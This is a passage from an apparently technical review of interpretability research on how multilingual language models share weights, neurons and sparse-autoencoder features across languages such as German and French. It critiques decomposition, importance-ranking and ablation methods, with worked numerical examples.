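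Strictly speaking, parameter decomposition means writing the weights as a sum of pieces, which neither ASPD nor the transcoder has to do. When Cao and colleagues penalised the transcoder for failing to add up to the matrix, its intruder score on Qwen fell to 0.36. Making the pieces easy to interpret may therefore partly conflict with making them add up to the actual weights. None of the tests measured how well a model predicts text when ASPD's pieces replace the original matrix.

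### Factors made mostly of zeros

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, starts from the weights and needs very little text. It approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that both contain many zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a rank-one piece that reads only a few of the input numbers and writes to only a few of the output numbers. All of these pieces are on at every token, whereas ASPD has only a few pieces on at a token, each of which can involve every number in the vector.

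SWD adjusts A and B in turn until their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text. For one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, 2,048 tokens were enough to keep the model's loss essentially unchanged, while the transcoders in the same comparison used at least 67 million tokens. Yan and colleagues then ranked the pieces by their contribution to specific tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, and tested the ranking by ablation.

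Errors build up when SWD replaces many matrices at once. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90 on held-out text. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered this to 3.44, but because they were trained to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, the result partly describes a new model.

When the number of nonzero values is limited, SWD is most accurate for inputs that are common in the sample text. Yan and colleagues used English educational web pages, so SWD could badly approximate a direction that matters only in German without affecting the English loss. Adding other languages would be easy because SWD needs so little text. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that uses no text and treats all input directions equally. It stayed closer to the original weights but reproduced the model's predictions less well when most values were zero.

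### An experiment with parallel sentences

Researchers have decomposed parts of multilingual models, but apparently no one has used such a decomposition to study how the models handle different languages. The closest work on weights is *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). Lizzo and Heck translated invented facts about fictional authors into several languages and examined how learning these facts changed a model's weights. For each language, they isolated a small set of directions in weight space. Removing the directions that the languages shared harmed all of them, while removing language-specific directions selectively affected one language. This is evidence that languages share structure in the weights, but it covers only weight changes tied to particular facts, not the mechanisms that a model already uses for grammar or vocabulary.

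*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) splits the activations of Qwen models into a shared part and language-specific parts, and one of its methods requires the same problems in every language. Such parallel text would be just as useful for decomposing weights, because a difference between German and French would then be less likely to come from the subject matter.

Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the numpy and pandas lines together and then separately on the 67-million-parameter model, and matched the resulting subcomponents. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one and 32 both. The same comparison could use a set of German sentences and their French translations in place of the two lines.

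The set would have to be large and varied. The numpy and pandas lines activate 77 subcomponents in the targeted decomposition and 1,708 in the full decomposition of the same model, partly because pieces that always act together can merge. Bushnaq and colleagues, replying to a comment on their method, similarly expected trouble with circuits that are all active on every token or always used together. If every German sentence in the data had a plural subject, for example, the method might merge "German" with "plural". The sentences should therefore vary in grammar and topic, and the general text should include other languages and code. The last point would also apply to ASPD, since Cao and colleagues trained it on Qwen with the mostly English Pile.

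One possible measure of sharing starts with the fraction of sentences in each language that need a given piece at one or more tokens. Call these fractions a for German and b for French. Then

sharing = sum of the smaller of a and b ÷ sum of the larger of a and b

with both sums taken over all pieces. Suppose that 80% of sentences in both languages need piece 1, that 60% of German sentences but no French ones need piece 2, and that the reverse holds for piece 3. Sharing is then 0.8 ÷ 2.0, or 0.4. Counting sentences instead of tokens reduces the effect of a tokenizer that breaks one language into smaller fragments.

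This number is hard to interpret without comparisons. The score between German sentences and their German paraphrases would show how high it can realistically go. The score between German and computer code would show how much of it comes from pieces the model uses for any text. Comparing translations with unrelated French sentences would help separate shared meaning from shared grammar.

Splitting could still cause a low score, so researchers should report the score before and after merging German-only and French-only pieces that write in the same direction.

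The final step is to delete pieces from the real weights and measure the loss in every language, including at least one that wasn't used to choose the pieces. Deleting "German-only" pieces should raise the loss mainly in German, while deleting shared pieces should raise it in both languages. Deleting random pieces of similar size would serve as a control. If the model still performs well in German without the "German-only" pieces, redundant mechanisms may be the reason. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs that their CSS decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms.

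Only a decomposition trained with adversarial ablations offers much protection against the false splits that ASPD allows. No one has shown that this training works on a model the size of Qwen-3-8B, which is nearly a hundred times larger than Vigouroux and Sharkey's 12-layer model. It would take less compute to start with a small model trained on equal amounts of German and French, which could learn both languages reasonably well and still be small enough for VPD.

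## Weights and neurons ranked by their importance to each language

Much of the evidence on how large models divide their parameters between languages comes from scoring every weight or neuron by its importance to a language or task, which is simpler than decomposition. Researchers select the highest-scoring weights or neurons and compare these sets across languages. They then remove a set and measure how much the model's performance drops. This approach is practical for models with billions of parameters, where VPD has not yet succeeded.

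Ranking scores existing weights or neurons, so it can't find new units as decomposition can. A rank-one subcomponent can involve every entry of a weight matrix, whereas a ranking scores each entry separately. Rankings also usually give each weight a single score for a whole dataset, while VPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance that varies from token to token.

### Scoring weights for mathematics

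*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* applied this approach to English, German, French and Hindi in three models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, a weight's score is

score = |weight| × size of the input number it multiplies

and the scores are added up over all texts. The "size" is the square root of the sum of squares over the text's tokens. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 6 scores 3, so it ranks above a weight of −2 whose input has size 1. The score ignores what later layers do with the result, so a high-scoring weight may have little effect on the answer.

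The researchers scored the weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and on general material such as RACE, a reading comprehension test. In each layer, they listed the top-scoring weights for each, using the same fraction both times. They then removed any weight on the general list from the maths list and called the remaining weights maths-specific.

Two languages were compared by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights in both languages' sets divided by the number in at least one.

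### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose a model has a million weights and two languages each get a random set of 10,000, or 1%. On average, 1% of the first set, or 100 weights, will also be in the second. The two sets together contain 19,900 different weights, so the Jaccard overlap is 100 ÷ 19,900, or about 0.5%. For random sets that each contain a fraction p of the weights, the expected overlap is approximately

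p ÷ (2 − p)

This gives 5.3% for sets of 10% and 17.6% for sets of 30%. An overlap of 16% would therefore be over thirty times the chance level for sets of 1%, but slightly below chance for sets of 30%.

The sizes of the sets also limit their maximum Jaccard overlap. If a German set is half as large as an English one and lies entirely inside it, the overlap is only 50%.

The study's own baseline accounts for the deleted weights by treating the mathematics and general lists as independent random sets. This replaces p with p(1 − p) in the formula, which again gives about 0.5% for lists of 1%, and 4.7% for lists of 10%.

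Real sets are not random, however, because a weight's size is part of its score in every language, so large weights tend to rank highly in all of them. Llama 3.2 1B has about 970 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, so a 1% list contains about 9.7 million, of which about 2.3 million remain after the deletions. In the extreme case, the mathematics lists for all languages would contain the same 9.7 million weights, and a random 2.3 million would remain on each list. The expected overlap would then be about 13%.

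That is probably too strict, because a shared list is itself a kind of sharing. But it shows how much the baseline depends on which weights could realistically have been selected. A better baseline would compare the German mathematics set with a French set built the same way for an unrelated task.

### German and French overlap most

The table gives the overlaps for lists of 1%, with RACE as the general material.

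| Language pair | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and French | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| English and French | 23% | 34% | 25% |
| English and German | 22% | 31% | 24% |
| German and Hindi | 22% | 20% | 23% |
| French and Hindi | 21% | 19% | 22% |
| English and Hindi | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Study's chance baseline | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If two sets are the same size, a Jaccard overlap of 38% means that they share 55% of their members. German and French therefore share a lot, even compared with the stricter baseline for Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap between English and Hindi is 16%, only slightly above that baseline of 13%.

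The overlap also varies between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between German and French rises from 38% in the first layer to 59% in the 14th of 32, then falls to 17% in the last. For English and Hindi, the figures for the same layers are 9%, 26% and 7%. This fits the idea that the first and last layers deal more with the words of a particular language, although the study did not test it.

Shared digits may explain some of the overlap. The translations kept the calculations intact, and the published Hindi examples use the same digits as the English ones. Weights that respond to "60 − 20" could therefore score highly in every language, and they would make up a larger share of the remaining weights once those needed for reading comprehension were deleted. Repeating the analysis with the numbers written out as words would help show how much of the overlap depends on shared digits.

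German overlaps more with French than with English, which is surprising because German and English are both Germanic languages. The researchers suggest that non-English languages may share a set of parameters distinct from those used for English. However, the same machine translation model produced the German, French and Hindi problems, while the English ones were originals, so the three translated sets could share some features of machine-translated text.

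### Why the English sets are larger

Differences in set size also affect these comparisons. In all three models, English had the largest maths-specific set and Hindi the smallest, which broadly matches how well the models solved the problems in each language. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, answered 34% correctly in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi. The researchers interpreted the larger English sets as a sign that the circuit for mathematics is more distributed and resilient in English.

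The sizes don't establish this, because the lists had the same length in every language before the deletions. The English set is larger only because fewer of its weights were also on the general list, which means that the weights the models use for mathematics and for reading overlap less in English than in Hindi. A model that struggles with Hindi might process all Hindi text in much the same way, and this alone would make the Hindi set small.

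So a better-learned language can have a larger set without having more mechanisms specific to it. The larger set lowers the Jaccard overlap, as the researchers point out when discussing why English overlaps less with Hindi than German does.

If the German and Hindi sets are the same size, and Hindi shares as many weights with English as with German, the English set would have to be about 1.6 times as large as the Hindi set in each of the three models for size alone to explain the figures in the table. Dividing the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set would largely remove the effect of set size. Restricting the comparison to problems that the model solves in both languages would also reduce the effect of unequal ability.

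### Removing the maths weights

With lists of 1% of the weights, setting the maths-specific weights to zero reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 96% to 98% in each of the four languages, but reduced its accuracy on RACE by only 4% to 7.5%.

The two tests differ in how sensitive they are to damage, though. GSM8K requires the model to write out several correct steps, whereas RACE offers four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% on RACE in Hindi before the weights were removed. Its relative loss of 6.7% is about 2.6 percentage points, or almost a fifth of its advantage over guessing. One of the published German answers from a damaged Llama 3.2 1B repeats "Die Antwort ist 4" ("The answer is 4") over and over. The drop in GSM8K scores may therefore be partly due to the models losing the ability to write coherent text.

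The pruning tables also lack a control that removes the same number of other weights. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Llama 2, includes such a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same kinds of module.

In a separate experiment in the mathematics study, the researchers removed random portions of each set of maths-specific weights in English, German and Hindi. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the fraction removed, and they concluded that the weights act collectively, rather than a few critical weights producing most of the effect.

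The loss varied little across the study's three random draws per fraction, which is reasonable evidence that the effect is spread over many weights. The straight line alone would not show this. If a single weight were essential, a random half of the set would contain it half the time, so the average loss would still be proportional to the fraction removed, but the loss would vary greatly between draws. The weights may still not form one mechanism, because many small, unrelated contributions could produce the same line.

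Removing weights occasionally improved the score. When the researchers removed about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, its English score on GSM8K rose by 19.3% under strict marking but only 4.7% under a more flexible method for finding the answer in the text. Most of the improvement came from the model following the requested format.

They also strengthened the maths-specific weights in Llama 3.2 1B by multiplying them by 1.1. This raised English accuracy by up to 9.7%, or about seven more correct answers out of 200. The gains mostly came from corrected arithmetic. In one example, the model had added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734, and after the change it gave the correct total of 694.

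### The same weights can do different things

Two languages may use different algorithms even if their most important weights overlap perfectly. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) maps the input (1, 1) to (2, 0) and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2). If German text produces the first input and French text produces the second, the two outputs are orthogonal. But all four weights have an absolute value of 1 and receive inputs of size 1 in both languages, so their importance scores are the same for German and French.

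A decomposition could split this matrix into two rank-one pieces, one that reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 0), and another that reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 1). Removing the first piece would destroy the German output and leave the French output intact, which could not be discovered by ranking the individual weights by this score.

The opposite error is also possible, because the overlap can be zero even when a matrix performs the same operation for both languages. The earlier example matrix produces the same "plural subject" output from (1, 0) in German and (0, 1) in French. Only its first column matters in German and only its second in French, so the important weights don't overlap.

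The measured overlap between two languages' important weights therefore depends on the coordinates in which a model happens to store its information. Researchers can use it to decide where to look for shared mechanisms, but the weight overlap between German and French could be higher or lower than the overlap between the mechanisms that process them.

Removing weights could give more direct evidence if researchers also tested each set on the other languages. The mathematics study evaluated the removals language by language. If removing weights found only in the German set also ruined the model's mathematics in French, the ranking would have missed something the languages share.

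### Core and language-specific lesions

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* did compare damage across languages, although mostly by an indirect measure. The researchers fine-tuned six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters on English, Chinese and French novels, separately for each language. They defined a weight's importance to a language as

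importance = |weight| × sum of |gradient| over the training steps

Because it uses the gradient of the loss, this score takes account of the model's predictions, unlike the one in the mathematics study.

The "core" is the top 1% of weights by total importance across the three languages. To find the weights specific to each language, the researchers converted importance to percentile ranks, subtracted the higher of a weight's ranks in the other two languages from its rank in the target language, and kept the top 1% by this difference. They then set the chosen weights, 1% of each component in each layer, to zero.

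These definitions only loosely match their names. A weight with importance scores of 10, 0 and 0 has a higher sum than one that scores 3 in every language, so a core weight may matter mainly in one language. A weight at the 50th percentile in French but the 5th in English and Chinese scores 0.45 for French. A weight at the 99th percentile in French and the 60th in English matters far more to French but scores only 0.39. The language-specific sets can therefore contain many weights of modest importance, which may be one reason why removing them did less damage.

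Removing the core severely damaged the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on an English test rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, equivalent to a rise in cross-entropy from 1.91 to 15.15 nats. This is much worse than guessing evenly among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens, which would give about 11.9 nats.

The researchers compared the intact and damaged models with brain scans of 112 people, who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language. For each small region of the brain, they used a linear model to predict the recorded activity from the language model's final-layer activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activity fell by an average of 60.32% after the core lesion.

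The language-specific lesions had smaller effects. In the Mistral-8B example, each one reduced the predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English lesion also reduced them more for French speakers than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion reduced them more for English speakers than for Chinese speakers. This is evidence that the language-specific sets capture something about their languages, and that English and French have more in common with each other than with Chinese.

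The core result is harder to interpret. A model that can no longer predict text will probably predict brain activity badly too, whichever weights caused the failure. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a control with randomly chosen weights makes a general loss of ability less plausible as the full explanation. However, random weights are typically much smaller than core ones, so removing the same number is a milder lesion. The researchers recommend varying the size of the lesions and comparing models whose language ability has fallen by the same amount.

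*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons involved in grammar in two conditions, with and without priming from a first language. Removing the neurons found in both conditions reduced accuracy more than twice as much as removing those found only with priming. But neurons that rank highly in both conditions are likely to be important in general, so a control should match the removed neurons in overall importance as well as number.

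The brain data cover only three languages and one story, and the French scans came from a different type of scanner. The fine-tuning texts also differed in more than language. The English ones were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, while the Chinese ones included *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Some "Chinese-specific" weights might therefore respond to the period or genre. Translations of the same books would have been better.

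### Neurons that become shared during training

Other studies rank neurons in the MLP layers. A neuron is a larger unit than a weight because it includes a vector of input weights (the read vector) and a vector of output weights (the write vector). If the same neuron responds to text about earthquakes in Spanish and in Chinese, both languages use the same write vector, though possibly different parts of the read vector.

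Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed such neurons through the training of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public checkpoints. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected sentences with and without each one in many languages. They scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguished the two kinds of sentence, and compared each concept's top 500 neurons across languages.

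Few of these neurons were shared between languages early in training. By the end, an average pair of languages in the 560-million-parameter model shared about 83 of their 500 neurons (one in six, or a Jaccard overlap of 9%), mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. By chance, two sets of 500 drawn from the model's roughly 98,000 hidden MLP neurons would share only two or three.

Riemenschneider and Frank also set the top 500 neurons for a concept to the values they typically had in Spanish sentences about it, then had the model generate text without a prompt. The checkpoint from training step 10,000 mainly wrote Spanish text related to the concept. The checkpoint from step 400,000 still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English.

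The neurons had apparently come to represent the concept with much less information about the language. The model may have written in English because it defaults to English when nothing specifies another language. Neurons identified from Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text. So the experiment supports the idea that representations of content are shared across languages, but it doesn't show that the model can use them equally well in every language.

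Neurons can also appear specific to a language because of its writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared neurons selected on ordinary text with those selected on text in shuffled order. Removing the neurons selected on both did the most damage, and in Hindi it disrupted how the model assembled words from fragments. Removing those selected only on ordinary text had weaker effects and sometimes improved predictions in English and French. Some of the neurons that matter most to a language may therefore deal with its spelling more than its grammar.

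### Neurons that move text between languages

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, asked how a model gets from language-specific activations to shared ones and back. They compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, sentences in different languages form separate clusters in the early layers, move closer together in the middle and separate again near the end.

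For each layer, one method calculates the average activation for a language and a "shared" average over that language and English. It then scores each neuron by how much its output alone moves the activations towards one of these averages. Type 1 neurons, in the first 20 layers, move them towards the shared average, and Type 2 neurons, in the last 12, move them towards the language's own average.

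The top 1,000 Type 1 neurons for Dutch and Italian had a Jaccard overlap of 75%, compared with 39% for Japanese and Dutch. For Type 2 neurons, the figures were 51% and 23%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by less than 0.5%. The lower Type 2 figures make sense, because Type 2 neurons lead to final representations specific to each language, whereas Type 1 neurons lead to representations that are similar across languages.

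Type 2 neurons also responded more selectively to their own language, and most were in the last layer. They may function like the German subcomponent in the last layer of the 67-million-parameter model, though no one has compared the two directly.

Tezuka and Inoue tested the Type 1 neurons by setting the top 1,000, about 0.2% of all neurons, to zero. They measured the effect on factual questions that the model originally answered fairly well, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the correct one.

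| Language | Original score | Change without Type 1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the pattern across languages does not fit the hypothesis well. The damage was by far the greatest for Dutch and Italian, which already lie close to English in the early layers and so should need the least change to reach the shared space.

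One explanation is that many of the Type 1 neurons for Dutch and Italian aren't specific to those languages. A neuron that helps produce ordinary activations in any language could score highly for a language whose activations are already near the shared average. Consistent with this, these neurons' activity had almost no correlation with whether the text was in Dutch or Italian.

Such general functions are more of a problem when neurons are set to zero. If a neuron typically has a value of 5 in Italian and 4 in other languages, setting it to zero removes much more than the difference between them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the neuron's value with one estimated from the other languages, 4 in this example. It also measures how concentrated the damage is in the target language. Applying both ideas to the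 Type 1 neurons, and including English questions in the test, would help show whether these neurons move Italian into a shared space or are needed for answering questions in general.

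## Sparse autoencoder studies of features shared across languages

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn new units from a model's activations, whereas ranking methods select from its existing weights or neurons. Researchers have applied SAEs to more languages and far larger models than any full parameter decomposition has covered, but SAE features give only indirect evidence about weights shared across languages.

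### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They tested both models in those 23 languages, including German, French, Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese.

The researchers took their sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection that labels the grammar of every word. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a classifier on activations from layer 16, halfway through the model. One classifier might recognise German plurals, and another the French past tense.

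They also trained an SAE on the same layer, using 250 million tokens from the Pile. Its dictionary had about 33,000 features, eight times the number of activation dimensions. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influenced each classifier, and kept the 32 most influential features for each combination of language and concept.

These sets had a Jaccard overlap of up to 50% across languages, depending on the concept. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features, whereas two random sets of this size would rarely share even one. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most concepts, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of training languages.

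Some features shared across languages are used for more than one concept. The sets of shared features for two concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, but the overlap was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the higher figure to words such as the French *il* ("he"), which mark both.

### From classifiers to translations

Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages, a lenient definition that would include a feature shared only by German and Dutch. When they ablated all the multilingual features, the average accuracy of the Llama 3 classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Most of the effect therefore came from features that many languages share, so the lenient definition is less of a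 problem.

However, the ablation tested the classifiers, not the language model's own predictions. The researchers had also chosen the features for their influence on those same classifiers, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. The result shows that much of the grammatical information in layer 16 lies along directions common to many languages, but not that Llama 3 uses those directions when it predicts a verb ending. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on the text the model generated.

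They tested the model's own behaviour by having it translate between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they picked one multilingual feature by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated. Activating a plural feature, for example, could make the model write about several scientists when the original sentence mentioned one. They then ran the classifiers on the translations, with 64 examples in each setting.

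Changing a single feature was often enough to change the number, gender or tense of the translation, although this failed for some concepts. The classifiers rarely detected a change in any other concept. But the researchers had to tune the strength of the change separately for different concepts and languages, often to values well outside the normal range. The model also sometimes produced nonsense.

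Changing the same direction had similar effects on text in several languages, so the later layers must respond to that direction in each language. This is better evidence than the classifier test.

### The weights on either side of a shared direction

An SAE at layer 16 does not show which weights produced a direction. In the earlier example of *die Kinder* and *les enfants*, separate German and French pieces could write to a single "plural" direction. The weights that use the direction could also be separate for the two languages.

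Suppose a later layer receives three numbers indicating plural, German and French. One neuron adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. It outputs 1 for a German plural, (1, 1, 0), and 0 for a German singular or anything in French. Another neuron does the same with the first and third numbers, so it responds only to French plurals.

If a researcher changes the first number from 0 to 1 at a singular noun, the model will produce a plural verb in both German and French, but through a different neuron in each language. Deleting the first neuron would damage agreement in German but not in French. An edit to a shared direction can therefore succeed in both languages even if they use separate weights before and after that direction.

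### Features for a single language

Other studies look for features that respond to one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages, including German and French. A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in that language, and less than half as often in every other language.

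Only 540 of about two million features qualified as specific to one language, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. The search required features to be active very often, so the small total doesn't mean that little in the model is specific to one language. A feature for German plural nouns, for example, would probably be active at fewer than 10% of tokens, too few to qualify. The definition also allowed features that were active in other languages. A feature active at 40% of German tokens and 19% of Dutch ones would count as specific to German, and one "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages.

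A feature that identifies a language may not control whether the model writes in it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. Qian and Scherrer chose passages that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

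Copying the activations switched most of the failing translations to English from about layer 16 onward. It worked equally well when the activations came from an unrelated passage, so they were not supplying the content of the translation. Adding the average difference between successful and failing runs had the same effect, which suggests that a single direction controls the switch. The content of the passage began to matter one layer later.

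Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch with SAE features. In each layer, they removed features associated with the original target language, added features associated with English, or did both. Between 0% and 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without intervention. When they used the full activations, 76% to 97% were. The SAE interventions failed with dictionaries of both 16,000 and 262,000 features, and also when they were made four times as strong.

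The opposite happened with closely related languages. The 50 top-ranked features accounted for more than 90% of the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, but even copying the full activations switched the language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without an intervention.

So an SAE can miss a direction that controls the output language, and it can find features that distinguish two languages without controlling which one the model writes. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token of the prompt, and the relevant signal for Nynorsk and Swedish may lie elsewhere. They found the same order of events in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the available SAEs reconstructed those models' activations too poorly for them to draw many conclusions about the features.

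This is consistent with the earlier finding, from a different study of Gemma 3, that ablating one feature suppressed French output. Preventing French and causing a switch to English are different interventions, and a feature may be sufficient for one but not the other.

### How the dictionary changes the verdict

Dictionary size can determine whether two languages appear to share a feature, even when the model is the same. As before, each activation in this example has three numbers, for plural, German and French. The table shows two dictionaries that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

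| Token | Activation | Active features, dictionary of three | Active features, dictionary of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| German singular | (0, 1, 0) | German | German singular |
| French singular | (0, 0, 1) | French | French singular |
| German plural | (1, 1, 0) | plural, German | German plural |
| French plural | (1, 0, 1) | plural, French | French plural |

The two languages share a "plural" feature in the three-feature dictionary but have no features in common in the four-feature one. If each kind of token is equally frequent, an average of 1.5 features are active per token in the smaller dictionary and 1 in the larger. SAE training penalises active features, so it favours splitting the "plural" feature by language once the dictionary has room for a fourth feature.

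A researcher who compared the features that distinguish plurals from singulars in each language would find complete overlap between the languages with the smaller dictionary and none with the larger. Ablating the smaller dictionary's "plural" feature would affect both languages, while ablating the larger dictionary's "German plural" feature would affect only German. Both results would be accurate about the activations, but the larger dictionary would not show that plurals in both languages have the same first number.

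Comparing the features' directions would partly reveal this. "German plural" and "French plural" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas "German singular" and "French singular" are at right angles. A study that only counts shared features would miss the connection.

Tests on transcoders by Bushnaq and colleagues showed that real dictionaries do split features in this way. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar division in models that represent images and text in one space, where many SAE features are active for only one of the two. Brinkmann and colleagues reported overlaps for a single dictionary size, so their figure of up to 50% might be lower with a larger dictionary or higher with a smaller one, but the shared features would still have a causal effect on translations.

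The text used to train the SAE also matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages, using the same amount of text and the same settings. It used them to control the output language of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The multilingual SAEs gave better control and better translations on Gemma, with smaller improvements on Llama.

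The same study found that an existing set of SAEs for Llama separated languages less clearly than the model's raw activations did. Anyone who used those SAEs to judge how many features languages share would probably overestimate the number.

This could also affect the results of Brinkmann and colleagues, who trained their SAEs on the mostly English Pile. A direction that occurs only in German might be too rare for the SAEs to learn. They measured how well Llama 3 predicted text when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. On a scale where 0% means deleting the activations and 100% means leaving them intact, the reconstructions scored 93% in English and French, 90% in German, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. The reconstructions could be missing features specific to the lower-scoring languages.

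### Penalties in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also has a version of this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues report that extra capacity matters much less for VPD than for transcoders in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a small model trained on simple stories. But VPD's frequency penalty can still split a piece that two languages share, as in the earlier worked example.

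A claim about sharing is therefore more convincing if it holds under different settings. Researchers can test this by training SAEs with several dictionary sizes on the same multilingual text, or by varying the weights on VPD's penalties. Qian and Scherrer, for example, used two dictionary sizes, which makes it less likely that their failure to reproduce the English switch was caused by one choice of dictionary.

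### An SAE version of the German edit

The German edit rescaled one piece of a value matrix. SAE features are directions in the activations, so an SAE has no such piece to rescale. The SAE's encoder calculates feature strengths afresh at every token, so the weights don't store strengths that a researcher could turn down.

A researcher could still use a feature's direction to edit weights. Let W be a weight matrix and d the direction of a German feature in its input, scaled to length 1. The edit

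W′ = W + (m − 1)(Wd)dᵀ

multiplies by m the matrix's response to the part of its input that lies along d. Like the German edit, this is a rank-one change with one adjustable number. Setting m to 0 has the same effect as deleting that direction from the input.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that such an edit could work. For each of nine languages, including French and Spanish but not German, the researchers deleted the directions of the two features most specific to that language from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The loss rose much more in the target language than in the others. However, deleting a direction from the residual stream affects every later matrix, not only one.

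In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish. Deng and colleagues use this overlap to explain why deleting the French features damaged Spanish in some layers, much as the German edit damaged Italian. SAE features, like subcomponents, can be shared between languages.

The weight edit is only an approximate counterpart of rescaling a VPD subcomponent. It changes everything the matrix does with the direction d, which may include several unrelated operations. It also discards the threshold that determines whether an SAE feature is active.

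The threshold matters because features overlap. Suppose the German feature points along (1, 0) and the French one along (0.6, 0.8). If a French token activates only the French feature, with strength 5, its activation is (3, 4). The encoder can correctly assign the German feature a value of zero, but the weight edit still scales the 3 units along (1, 0). With m set to 0, the edited matrix would act as if the token's activation were (0, 4), which could damage the model's French.

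In this example, a researcher could fix the problem by reading along (1, −0.75), which gives 5 for a German token of (5, 0) and 0 for the French one. But an SAE dictionary is overcomplete (it has many more features than the activations have dimensions), so no read vector can be at right angles to all the other features, and some overlap will remain. The encoder can zero out a weak signal that falls below its threshold, but a weight matrix always passes it on.

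Being overcomplete does not by itself rule out a weight edit, since VPD can also use more pieces than a matrix has dimensions. But VPD's pieces are trained to add up to the matrix and to be removable from it where they are unimportant, and SAE training doesn't require either property.

A transcoder trained on a single matrix would be a closer match because, in Cao and colleagues' formulation, each of its features defines a rank-one matrix. A researcher could add a multiple of this rank-one matrix to the original, although ordinary transcoder training does not include a test of whether the change would harm the model's behaviour in other languages.

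### Steering only where German occurs

SAE studies more often use steering, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights. The simplest form adds the same vector at every token, so a vector that suppresses German would also disturb English. In the earlier invented example, reversing the German subcomponent shifted its contribution by 16 units at a German token but only 0.2 at an English one. Adding a constant vector of 16 units would shift the activations at both tokens by 16.

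The side effects may be smaller in practice than this suggests. Andrylie and colleagues subtracted language-specific features at every token, and this still harmed mainly the target language. Adding the features disrupted other languages more than subtracting them did, possibly because an unusually high value for an already inactive feature affects later layers, while an unusually low one has little effect.

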